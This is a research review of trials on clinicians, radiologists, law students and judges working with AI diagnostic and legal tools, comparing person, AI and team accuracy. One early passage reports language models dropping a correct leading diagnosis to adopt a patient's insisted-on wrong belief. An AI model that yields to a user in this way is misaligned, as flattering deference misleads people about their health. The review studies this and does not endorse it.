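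As another safeguard against harmful next steps, the researchers ran the model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. The filtered output repeated an average of 5.3% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, down from 32.1%. The filter also discarded about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps. It would suit a list of possible diagnoses less well, because it removes anything the model finds only occasionally.

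Newer models still yield to a user's insistence, though less often. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Another model played a patient who insisted on a diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, averaged over several kinds of wrong diagnosis, including invented diseases. When the patient proposed a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%.

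GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, so in about 26% it moved to something the patient had not proposed. A patient who only expressed doubt, without naming a diagnosis, also changed models' answers more often than most of the patients who named one. So when a user pushes back, the model may drop its original finding without repeating the user's belief. These figures cover only the leading diagnosis. The original diagnosis could have stayed lower on the list, and some changes may have replaced a wrong diagnosis with a better one.

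### Facts that never reach the model

In these experiments, the model always had the full case, but members of the public asking about their own symptoms have to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios to assess as if they were the patient. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

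Given the full scenario and the questions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of these users of naming a relevant condition. People using the models did no better than the control group on the course of action.

In the transcripts, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. So roughly 26 points of the gap arose before the person had a relevant suggestion to accept or reject. At least 34 more points were lost between the conversation and the person's answer.

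The first loss may be somewhat overstated. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so longer lists had an advantage, and the models may have named more conditions when asked directly than the 2.21 they averaged in conversation. But missing facts clearly contributed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Participants had the whole scenario on screen and could have copied it in, so they left facts out because they didn't realise they mattered or didn't think to include them. One participant left facts out deliberately, to test the model's suggestions later.

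Some people also asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which a model can answer correctly without raising any other explanation. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term in the person's message that was not central to the case. Small differences in wording could also affect the model's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

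The second loss came from how people chose among the models' suggestions, so better descriptions of symptoms would not have fixed it. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those in people's final answers, so people picked out the relevant ones barely better than chance.

All three models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions, but testing that requires real users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the model identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Its results also did not show which scenarios real people would find difficult. The simulated patients in Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment may be equally unlike real ones.

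A patient can also mention every relevant fact and still get a worse answer. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that all 12 models tested were less accurate when the same clinical facts came in a patient's voice rather than a clinician's. In one case, most models mistook a patient's metaphor for a hallucination and chose the wrong form of dementia. Larger models were more accurate overall but no less affected by the change of voice. Models reasoned better when they first restated the account as a clinician would, but this cannot recover a symptom that the patient never mentioned.

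## Physicians using diagnostic AI

A physician and an AI working together can miss a correct diagnosis that one of them would have made alone. This can happen in three ways. The AI's finding may never reach the physician, perhaps because the physician asked a narrow question. The physician may see the finding and reject it. Or the physician may have the right answer and give it up for a wrong suggestion from the AI. Only the first two can make a physician with an AI do worse than that AI alone, because a physician who copied the AI's mistakes would do only as badly as the AI. A clinical trial can distinguish the three only if it records what the AI showed and how the physician responded.

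Much of the debate starts from a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps.

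Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined.

That score measures more than noticing. Of the 19 points available per case, 12 are for the evidence a physician writes down for and against the three diagnoses, and only 3 are for listing plausible diagnoses. A model that writes out its evidence in full earns points that a physician spending under nine minutes on a case may miss. The 92% also comes from only 18 answers, three for each case. GPT-4 probably did better than the physicians, but the gap doesn't show that it thought of many diagnoses they had missed.

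The researchers had transcripts from 22 of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4, and all 22 had used it, so the physicians did not simply neglect the tool. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have prompted GPT-4 poorly, in which case many of its findings never reached them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, lists two other proposed explanations: physicians may have stuck to their first list of diagnoses, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of the three.

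### The same cases with a different interface

A year later, Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring scheme with 70 clinicians and a customized GPT-4. This is the trial in which the AI's "independent" lists often repeated what clinicians had written. Clinicians pasted in the whole case, and the system offered five diagnoses and seven next steps. It could also show its own analysis beside the clinician's and critique each diagnosis.

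| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources | 74% | 75% |
| With AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% to 90% |

The published paper gives the score for AI alone as 90% in its abstract, 87% in its results, and a median of 89.5% in its discussion. All three are slightly higher than the scores of the clinicians who used the AI, but the differences were not statistically significant.

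The AI alone did no better in the second trial than in the first, so a stronger model can't explain why clinicians gained more from using it in the second. A likely reason is that pasting in the full case let clinicians see more of the AI's findings, which fits the idea that physicians in the first trial missed findings because of poor prompts. But nobody randomly assigned clinicians to the ordinary or the customized version, and the second group also had more practice, with 39% using generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first trial.

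The 75% for usual resources comes from clinicians who answered first, then consulted the AI and revised, so their rise to 82% includes any benefit of a second look. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable, these clinicians' scores rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, or 8%. Of the 12 falls, 11 were by one point out of four, while 29 of the 52 rises were by two points or more.

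Some of the 12 scores that fell may reflect second thoughts that clinicians would have had without the AI. In the AMIE study, physicians who revised their diagnoses with a search engine dropped about as many correct ones as those who revised with the AI. A lower score could also mean that a clinician replaced a useful test with a less useful one but kept the right diagnosis.

### Correct suggestions that physicians reject

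The AMIE study left some doubt about which of the AI's diagnoses physicians had seen. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by showing radiologists fixed text from GPT-4. Each of the 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing their answers rather than choosing from a list. One group worked alone. The other groups saw either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

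| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis was correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was correct | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain over radiologists working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct. Only the 12.2-point gain is clearly different from zero, and GPT-4 alone still outscored every group.

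In 6% to 25% of cases, depending on the format, radiologists had the correct diagnosis on their screen but gave a different answer. Most of these errors were failures of judgment, since the radiologists had the finding in front of them. The list of five diagnoses also did the most to encourage wrong answers. It included the correct diagnosis in 80% of the 20 cases but ranked it first in only 65%, so in three cases a wrong answer ranked above the right one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can look complete and discourage people from thinking of others.

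The comparison between formats is less reliable than it looks in the table, because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format. The step-by-step version no longer had a significant advantage when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, so part of its benefit may have come from better answers.

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, an AI that searches the medical literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed every case alone, then saw PULSE's answer and revised their own. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of the diagnoses they had first got wrong.

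PULSE's first diagnosis was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. The published percentages imply that each specialist was still wrong in 4 to 10 of the 47 cases (9% to 21%) after seeing PULSE's diagnosis. Each was right in at most 3 of the 35 cases (9%) that PULSE got wrong. The specialists' final accuracy was between 48% and 56%, well above the 35% that junior specialists averaged alone but below PULSE's 57%.

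PULSE also did better than the specialists when each listed four diagnoses. Its lists included the correct diagnosis in 79% of cases, compared with 67% to 76% for the specialists who had seen its output. Better prompting would not have closed that gap, because these specialists already had PULSE's answer.

Another three specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output from the start. They correctly diagnosed 3 to 14 of the cases PULSE got wrong, but misdiagnosed 6 to 20 of the cases it got right. They followed it less closely than the specialists who had diagnosed alone first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that found the opposite, with clinicians deferring more when they saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view. Huang and colleagues compared small groups of different people, so their result is weak evidence against that pattern.

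### Wrong suggestions that physicians accept

Researchers can plant errors in an AI's advice to measure how much wrong advice harms physicians' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the recommendations in three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

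Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include three cases in which everyone had sound advice. If the errors affected results only in the other three, the differences there were about twice as large, roughly 28 and 37 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

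Nobody in the trial worked without AI. On the three altered cases, the comparison group had correct advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice. A physician who ignored the AI would also have done worse than the comparison group. The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not remove the problem, but it cannot show whether training reduced it.

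*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a Madrid trial in which 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated diagnoses, but the physicians saw them in only 140 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, the researchers could check how often physicians made the same mistakes as the AI without having seen its suggestions.

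| Physician's first diagnosis | AI suggestions hidden | AI suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, when the AI's suggestion was correct | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Correct, when the AI's suggestion was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Same as the AI's wrong suggestion | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

The second row and the totals in the first row come from subtracting the published counts. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time, but they would probably have given it 40% of the time without the suggestion. Counting every match as over-reliance would therefore greatly overstate how often physicians over-relied on the AI. The remaining 17-point difference is not statistically significant.

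The middle row gives more reason to doubt the union assumption. When physicians couldn't see the AI's suggestions, they were right and the AI wrong in 14 of 120 consultations (12%), which were the cases where they could have corrected it. When they could see the suggestions, this happened in only 6 of 140 (4%). The counts are small, but they suggest that seeing the AI's suggestions led physicians to miss many of the diagnoses that only they would have got right.

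Even so, the copilot helped overall. After adjustment, physicians included a correct diagnosis among their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it. The physicians without it also had no reference materials, so a clinic should expect a smaller gain. One author works for Medsys AI, which makes the copilot. GPT-4o ran both the simulated patients and part of the copilot, so the patients may have described their symptoms in ways that suited the copilot.

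The benefit was greatest in the cases that physicians found hardest, while in the easiest quarter accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the AI. But the researchers defined difficulty by how often physicians without the AI got each case right in this same trial. Some cases will have seemed easy only because those physicians happened to do well on them, and accuracy on those cases would be lower in the AI group even if the AI had no effect.

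One way to reduce the harm is to tell physicians which suggestions to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained to use AI reviewed ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which had planted errors in the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error, and they may detect a planted mistake more easily than one that language models tend to share.

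Evidence from real clinics shows less sign of copying. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, researchers did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. Physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale, though the notes would have looked just as similar if they had ignored it.

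### Radiologists and AI reading the same image

Radiologists can also lose accuracy by combining their own view with the AI's incorrectly. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and two colleagues, 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays. The AI outperformed about three quarters of them, but those who could see its predictions did about as well on average as those who couldn't. Moehring told Wharton Human AI Research that the radiologists did change their assessments in response to the AI. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they overlooked that both were often based on the same information.

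An invented example shows what happens when a radiologist wrongly treats an AI's estimate as independent evidence. Suppose the odds of a disease are even before anyone reads the scan, and the radiologist and the AI each then estimate a 60% chance of it, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the two estimates came from independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds, giving 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. But if both rest entirely on the same faint shadow, the AI's estimate adds no evidence and the answer should stay at 60%. A radiologist who multiplies the odds anyway becomes too confident, and may order treatment that the evidence doesn't justify.

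Moehring says this double counting made performance worse when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists could see the AI's prediction, so this was a failure of judgment rather than of noticing. Moehring adds that, as in the earlier example of easy and hard items, a slightly weaker AI could sometimes help more if it drew on information the radiologist doesn't already have.

Radiologists may give the AI too little weight only at first. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists across a hospital system, before and after it introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the first year, radiologists disagreed with 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year this had fallen to 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3%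 of cases throughout.

A rejected flag may have been a false alarm, so the fall in rejections doesn't show whether radiologists were getting better or worse at using the AI. They may have learned from how flagged patients turned out, or they may have started checking less carefully. They diagnosed an embolism on 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% after. The AI may have made little difference, or it may have helped radiologists find some clots while they missed about as many others that they would once have reported.

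The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who hovered on about 8% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time. Agreement rose to 91% among those who hovered on about 26%, then fell back to 81% among those who hovered on about 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts and the last group examined them critically. If so, radiologists who barely look at the AI's findings can reject them at the same rate as those who consider them. Hovering is an imperfect measure of attention, since a radiologist can study the scan itself without doing it.

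Large screening trials give more encouraging results. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, physicians with AI support found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening because it points to a specific spot that the physician can check quickly. Checking a suggested diagnosis for a complicated case takes nearly as much thought as reaching one independently.

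These trials show gains over standard practice, but physicians may still catch fewer of the findings that the AI misses than they would alone. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

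Wrong suggestions can do similar damage. In an experiment by Dratsch and others that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers first showed ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

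### Whether adding a physician lowers accuracy

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors on whether AI alone might soon provide better care than physicians using AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their argument that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. They cite the meta-analysis of 106 experiments and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone.

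The essay gives two reasons. The first is that people often distrust advice from algorithms, and experts distrust it most. The second is that physicians may lose skill as they come to depend on AI. At four Polish endoscopy centres, for example, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. Sánchez cautions that these figures compare two three-month periods, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

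PULSE supports the essay's argument, since the specialists who revised after seeing its answers corrected few of its mistakes and changed more of its right answers to wrong ones. But the accuracy lost by adding a physician also depends on the interface. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay uses the gap between 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it. With the same cases and a customized GPT-4, that 16-point gap shrank to between 2 and 8 points. A hospital that relied on the first trial alone might remove physicians when it could have redesigned the software.

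The main objection is that nearly all the data come from written cases and simulated tasks. In a written case, somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which results to include. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases left out this work and suggest that the format may favour language models because they train on similar text. epocrates also points out that one of the essay's authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

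Some evidence on gathering information comes from 159 simulated consultations. Physician judges rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians. But simulated patients may be easier to question than real people, who often left out facts that language models needed.

The Madrid trial shows how hard it is to separate the physician's contribution from the AI's. Its researchers found no significant difference between physicians using the copilot and the AI's own suggestions, but those suggestions also depended on the physician. The AI heard only the conversation, while the physician asked the questions and performed the simulated examination.

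## Lawyers and judges using AI

Law offers a more direct way to measure noticing than medicine does. Lawyers train in issue spotting, which *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) defines as working out which legal questions and facts matter in a situation or document. Experts can list in advance the issues a good answer should raise, and a marker can then check which ones a lawyer or an AI found. Taiwan's bar exam, for example, has official lists of key points for its essay questions (*TW-LegalBench*, 2026). Contract review can be marked the same way. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested its language model for Japanese law on single contract clauses, each with a checklist of three to six points based on official commentary. One version of the model raised 24% of the points.

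Written answers also let a marker score noticing and judging separately. A student who sees that a contract may be void, then wrongly concludes that it is valid, has still noticed the issue. Most experiments on lawyers using AI report overall grades, which hide that difference.

### Law exams with GPT-4

In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) tested how students did on law school exams with and without GPT-4. According to JD Journal (2023), 48 students from an introductory law course and an insurance law course took a first exam without AI and a second with it. Their multiple-choice scores rose by 29 percentage points, but their essay scores did not improve significantly.

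GPT-4 helped students most on multiple-choice questions, where they had less to notice because the possible answers were printed. Essay questions left them to find the issues themselves. GPT-4 may still have helped students raise more issues in their essays, because an essay grade also depends on how well the student states and applies the law, and a loss there could offset a gain in issues raised.

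Students at the bottom of the class improved by 45% with GPT-4, and those at the top did 20% worse, according to Legal Cheek's *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*. If the researchers ranked students by their first exam, some of this would have happened without AI, since the bottom group would include people who had a bad day and the top group people who had a lucky one. Schwarcz suggested that strong students might have relied on the AI and reasoned less for themselves. He told JD Journal that "once someone frames an issue for you", you stop assessing it independently. This would resemble a mark redirecting a radiologist's search, but exam scores can't show whether it happened.

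Choi and Schwarcz also graded exams that GPT-4 wrote alone. With basic prompts, it performed at the level of a mediocre student. With the best prompts, it scored higher than the average student, with or without access to GPT-4. Students would have needed equally good prompts to get the same answers, so part of their shortfall may have come from weaker prompts rather than from poor judgment about which answers to accept.

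### Realistic legal work

Later trials used tasks closer to a junior lawyer's job than exams are. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 trial in which 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a contract. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. LawNext (2025) reports that quality rose in four of the six tasks, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Both tools also saved time on five tasks.

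The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. With o1-preview, students' legal analysis also improved in three tasks. Their memos may have raised more issues or treated the same issues in more depth, and either could earn a higher mark for analysis. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The researchers counted hallucinations, which include invented cases, and found 11 in work done with o1-preview and 3 in work done with Vincent, which was about the same number as in work done without AI. The reported results don't include a count of the issues students missed. The trial also had no AI-only arm, so it can't show whether students kept everything the tools would have found.

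In a 2026 trial, Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested whether people understand legal material less well after an AI has helped them read it. About 100 students read five sources on an unfamiliar area of law and wrote a memo setting out the rule's elements and exceptions. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the students then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI.

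Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the students who had used Gemini wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better and also did better on the client's problem, where the researchers had expected them to do worse. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that their advantage on the problem disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first memo. AI help therefore doesn't always leave people with a poorer grasp of what they read. However, these students had good instructions, which told them to check Gemini's answer against the sources and ask follow-up questions.

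A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that the unaided students had too little time to absorb the sources. One of the researchers replied that the sources totaled less than 5,000 words and that unaided students used an average of 69 of the 75 minutes allowed. But the researchers did not record how students divided their time between reading and writing, so a student whose memo left out an exception may never have noticed it or may have had no time to write it down.

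*Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, from Midwest Frontier AI, describes a last task in which all the students had 20 minutes to revise their work with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, and some strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students let the AI blur wording they had chosen carefully, though he calls this speculation. If he is right, a person can notice a point, write it down and still lose it in editing. But no group revised without AI for comparison, and memos that got a lucky high mark the first time would tend to score lower the second time anyway.

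### Contracts

Companies that sell legal AI have often tested it against lawyers, but usually without also testing lawyers who use it. In a 2018 test by LawGeex, the company's software reviewed five non-disclosure agreements with 94% accuracy, while 20 US lawyers averaged 85%. The best lawyers did better than the software, according to Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*. A more recent comparison, described in BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown*, scored 19 contract reviews partly on issue spotting. A lawyer averaged 4.56 out of 10 and the AI product Ivo averaged 4.52. Neither test shows whether the lawyers and the software found the same problems, or what a lawyer using the software would have found.

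A 2025 LegalBenchmarks.ai study of contract drafting included lawyers using AI. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025) reports that 56.7% of lawyers' drafts were reliable, compared with 57% for AI tools and 61.5% for lawyers using AI. The 57% is an average across tools, so these figures alone don't establish complementarity. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced reliable drafts 73.3% of the time, according to LawNext (2025), so a lawyer who simply adopted its drafts would have beaten the average lawyer using AI. The best lawyer scored 70%, a difference of one draft in a study with only 30 tasks. The reliability scores also don't measure which risks to the client the drafter thought of.

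Kahn (2025) reports in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* that AI at the law firm Quinn Emanuel drafts research memos that junior lawyers used to spend days preparing. The junior lawyers now check and edit the drafts. If the AI misses an issue that they would have found through their own research, that issue will reach the client only if they think of it while checking.

### Checking default judgments

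The legal experiment that tells us most about the union assumption concerns lawsuits over unpaid debts. If the person being sued doesn't respond, a US court can rule for the company that sued, which is called a default judgment. Court staff must first check that the company's paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant on GPT-4.1 to help staff at the Los Angeles court with these checks. For each requirement, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on.

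Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, and about half of the students used the assistant. The cases averaged 55 pages, and students had ten minutes for each. In each case, they checked seven requirements, such as whether the company had documented the date of the last payment. Each arm produced 204 case reviews, or 1,428 decisions. The first two rows below are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, and the third averages accuracy over the seven requirements.

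| | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) | not reported |
| Sound requirements wrongly rejected | about 145 | about 77 | not reported |
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% | about 93% |

Students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The advantage is small and not statistically significant, but it is better than the average result in the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, where teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Students using the assistant also spent 26% less time on each requirement than students working alone.

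Students with the assistant made about 76 fewer errors than students working alone, and 68 of those were false alarms, in which a student rejected a sound requirement. They caught only eight more defects, six of them on the requirement that the company not request more money than it had originally claimed. On the requirement about the debtor's address, they caught 12 of 19 defects, while students working alone caught 13.

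A student can raise a false alarm in this task by overlooking evidence. If they miss the one page that proves the payment date, they will conclude that the company never proved it. When the assistant quotes that page, the student can quickly check it instead of searching the file. Worledge and colleagues suggest using AI assistants for tasks like this, where people can verify an answer faster than they can find one.

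Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues found this over-reliance across the requirements. It affected few cases on each, and students gained more from correct recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones.

The published results don't include how many defects the assistant catches alone, so nobody can calculate how many different defects the student and the assistant would catch working apart, or what share of those they caught together. The checklist also told students what to look for, whereas part of the skill of issue spotting is realising that a question exists. A defect outside the checklist's seven requirements would not have counted. The researchers compiled the answer key from the majority view of three law students per case, who did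 not always agree.

Actual court staff may have more to gain. They average about four minutes per case and work without this checklist. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 for failing these requirements.

### A risk score for bail decisions

Judges in some US courts see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to release someone who has just been arrested. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A fixed formula uses the arrested person's age and criminal history to rate three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns those ratings into a recommendation.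 The judge can either require cash bail (a deposit) or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

The analysis covers 1,891 cases, with the judge shown the score in a random selection of them. The judge went against the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 25% after seeing it. The judge required cash bail about equally often either way, in 25% and 26% of cases.

Deciding which of these decisions were right is difficult. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond, but nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would otherwise have done. Randomization gets around this problem. In each arm, let b be the share of all cases in which the person got a signature bond and then misbehaved, and g the share in which the person got one and behaved well. If w is the unknown share who would behave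 well on a signature bond, then

error rate = b + (w − g)

Because the cases were assigned at random, w should be the same in both arms, and it cancels out when the researchers subtract one arm's error rate from the other's. They found no significant difference for any of the three risks. The score changed some of the judge's decisions without making them more accurate overall.

No defendant had bail set by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its error rate. Always following the score's recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants, and to more errors overall when judged by new violent crime. The higher overall error rate is largely due to the score's strictness. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while only 5% of cases led to a new violent crime. Someone who considers a violent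 crime far worse than unnecessary cash bail could still prefer to follow the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method.

The trial tests how judges weigh facts more than whether they notice them. A score combines facts about a person's record into a number, without identifying any new fact or argument for release. It might prompt a judge to look at the record again, but the judge still chooses between the same two options. The result is therefore weak evidence that an AI that lists overlooked arguments would also fail to help.

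Other studies of judges have mostly addressed the same kind of question. In *Man and Machine*, a review focused on criminal risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a second randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in Utah, using all the information the judges had, including written police statements justifying an arrest. Those statements contain details that a formula based on age and criminal history leaves out.

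### A trial that would count issues

The table shows which comparisons each study made and what it measured.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Schwarcz | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exam scores |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Quality, hallucinations, time |
| 2026 trial described by Minnesota Law | Yes | No | Yes | Quality of memos |
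| LegalBenchmarks.ai, reported by Artificial Lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reliability of drafts |
| Worledge and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accuracy for all three, defects caught for two |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Yes | Estimated | Yes | Errors in bail decisions |

None of these studies compares the issues found by the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. There is therefore little evidence on whether lawyers using AI notice every issue that either would notice alone, even though this would be easier to measure in law than in most fields.

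A suitable trial could ask practising lawyers to review contracts, with a description of the client, and randomly assign some of them to work with an AI from the start. The AI would also review each contract alone several times, and some lawyers would review the same contracts twice without it. These repeat reviews would show how many issues are found on one attempt but missed on the next. Everyone would list the issues they found before giving any advice, and the researchers would score the advice separately.

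A panel of experienced lawyers would then judge every issue on every list, without knowing who had raised it. Someone would first have to rewrite the lists in a uniform style, because the panel might otherwise recognise the AI's prose. The panel should accept valid issues it had not thought of itself, or the scoring would favour people who think like the panel. The software would also need to save what the AI showed each lawyer, so that researchers could tell whether the AI never raised an issue missing from the final list or the lawyer saw it and left it out.

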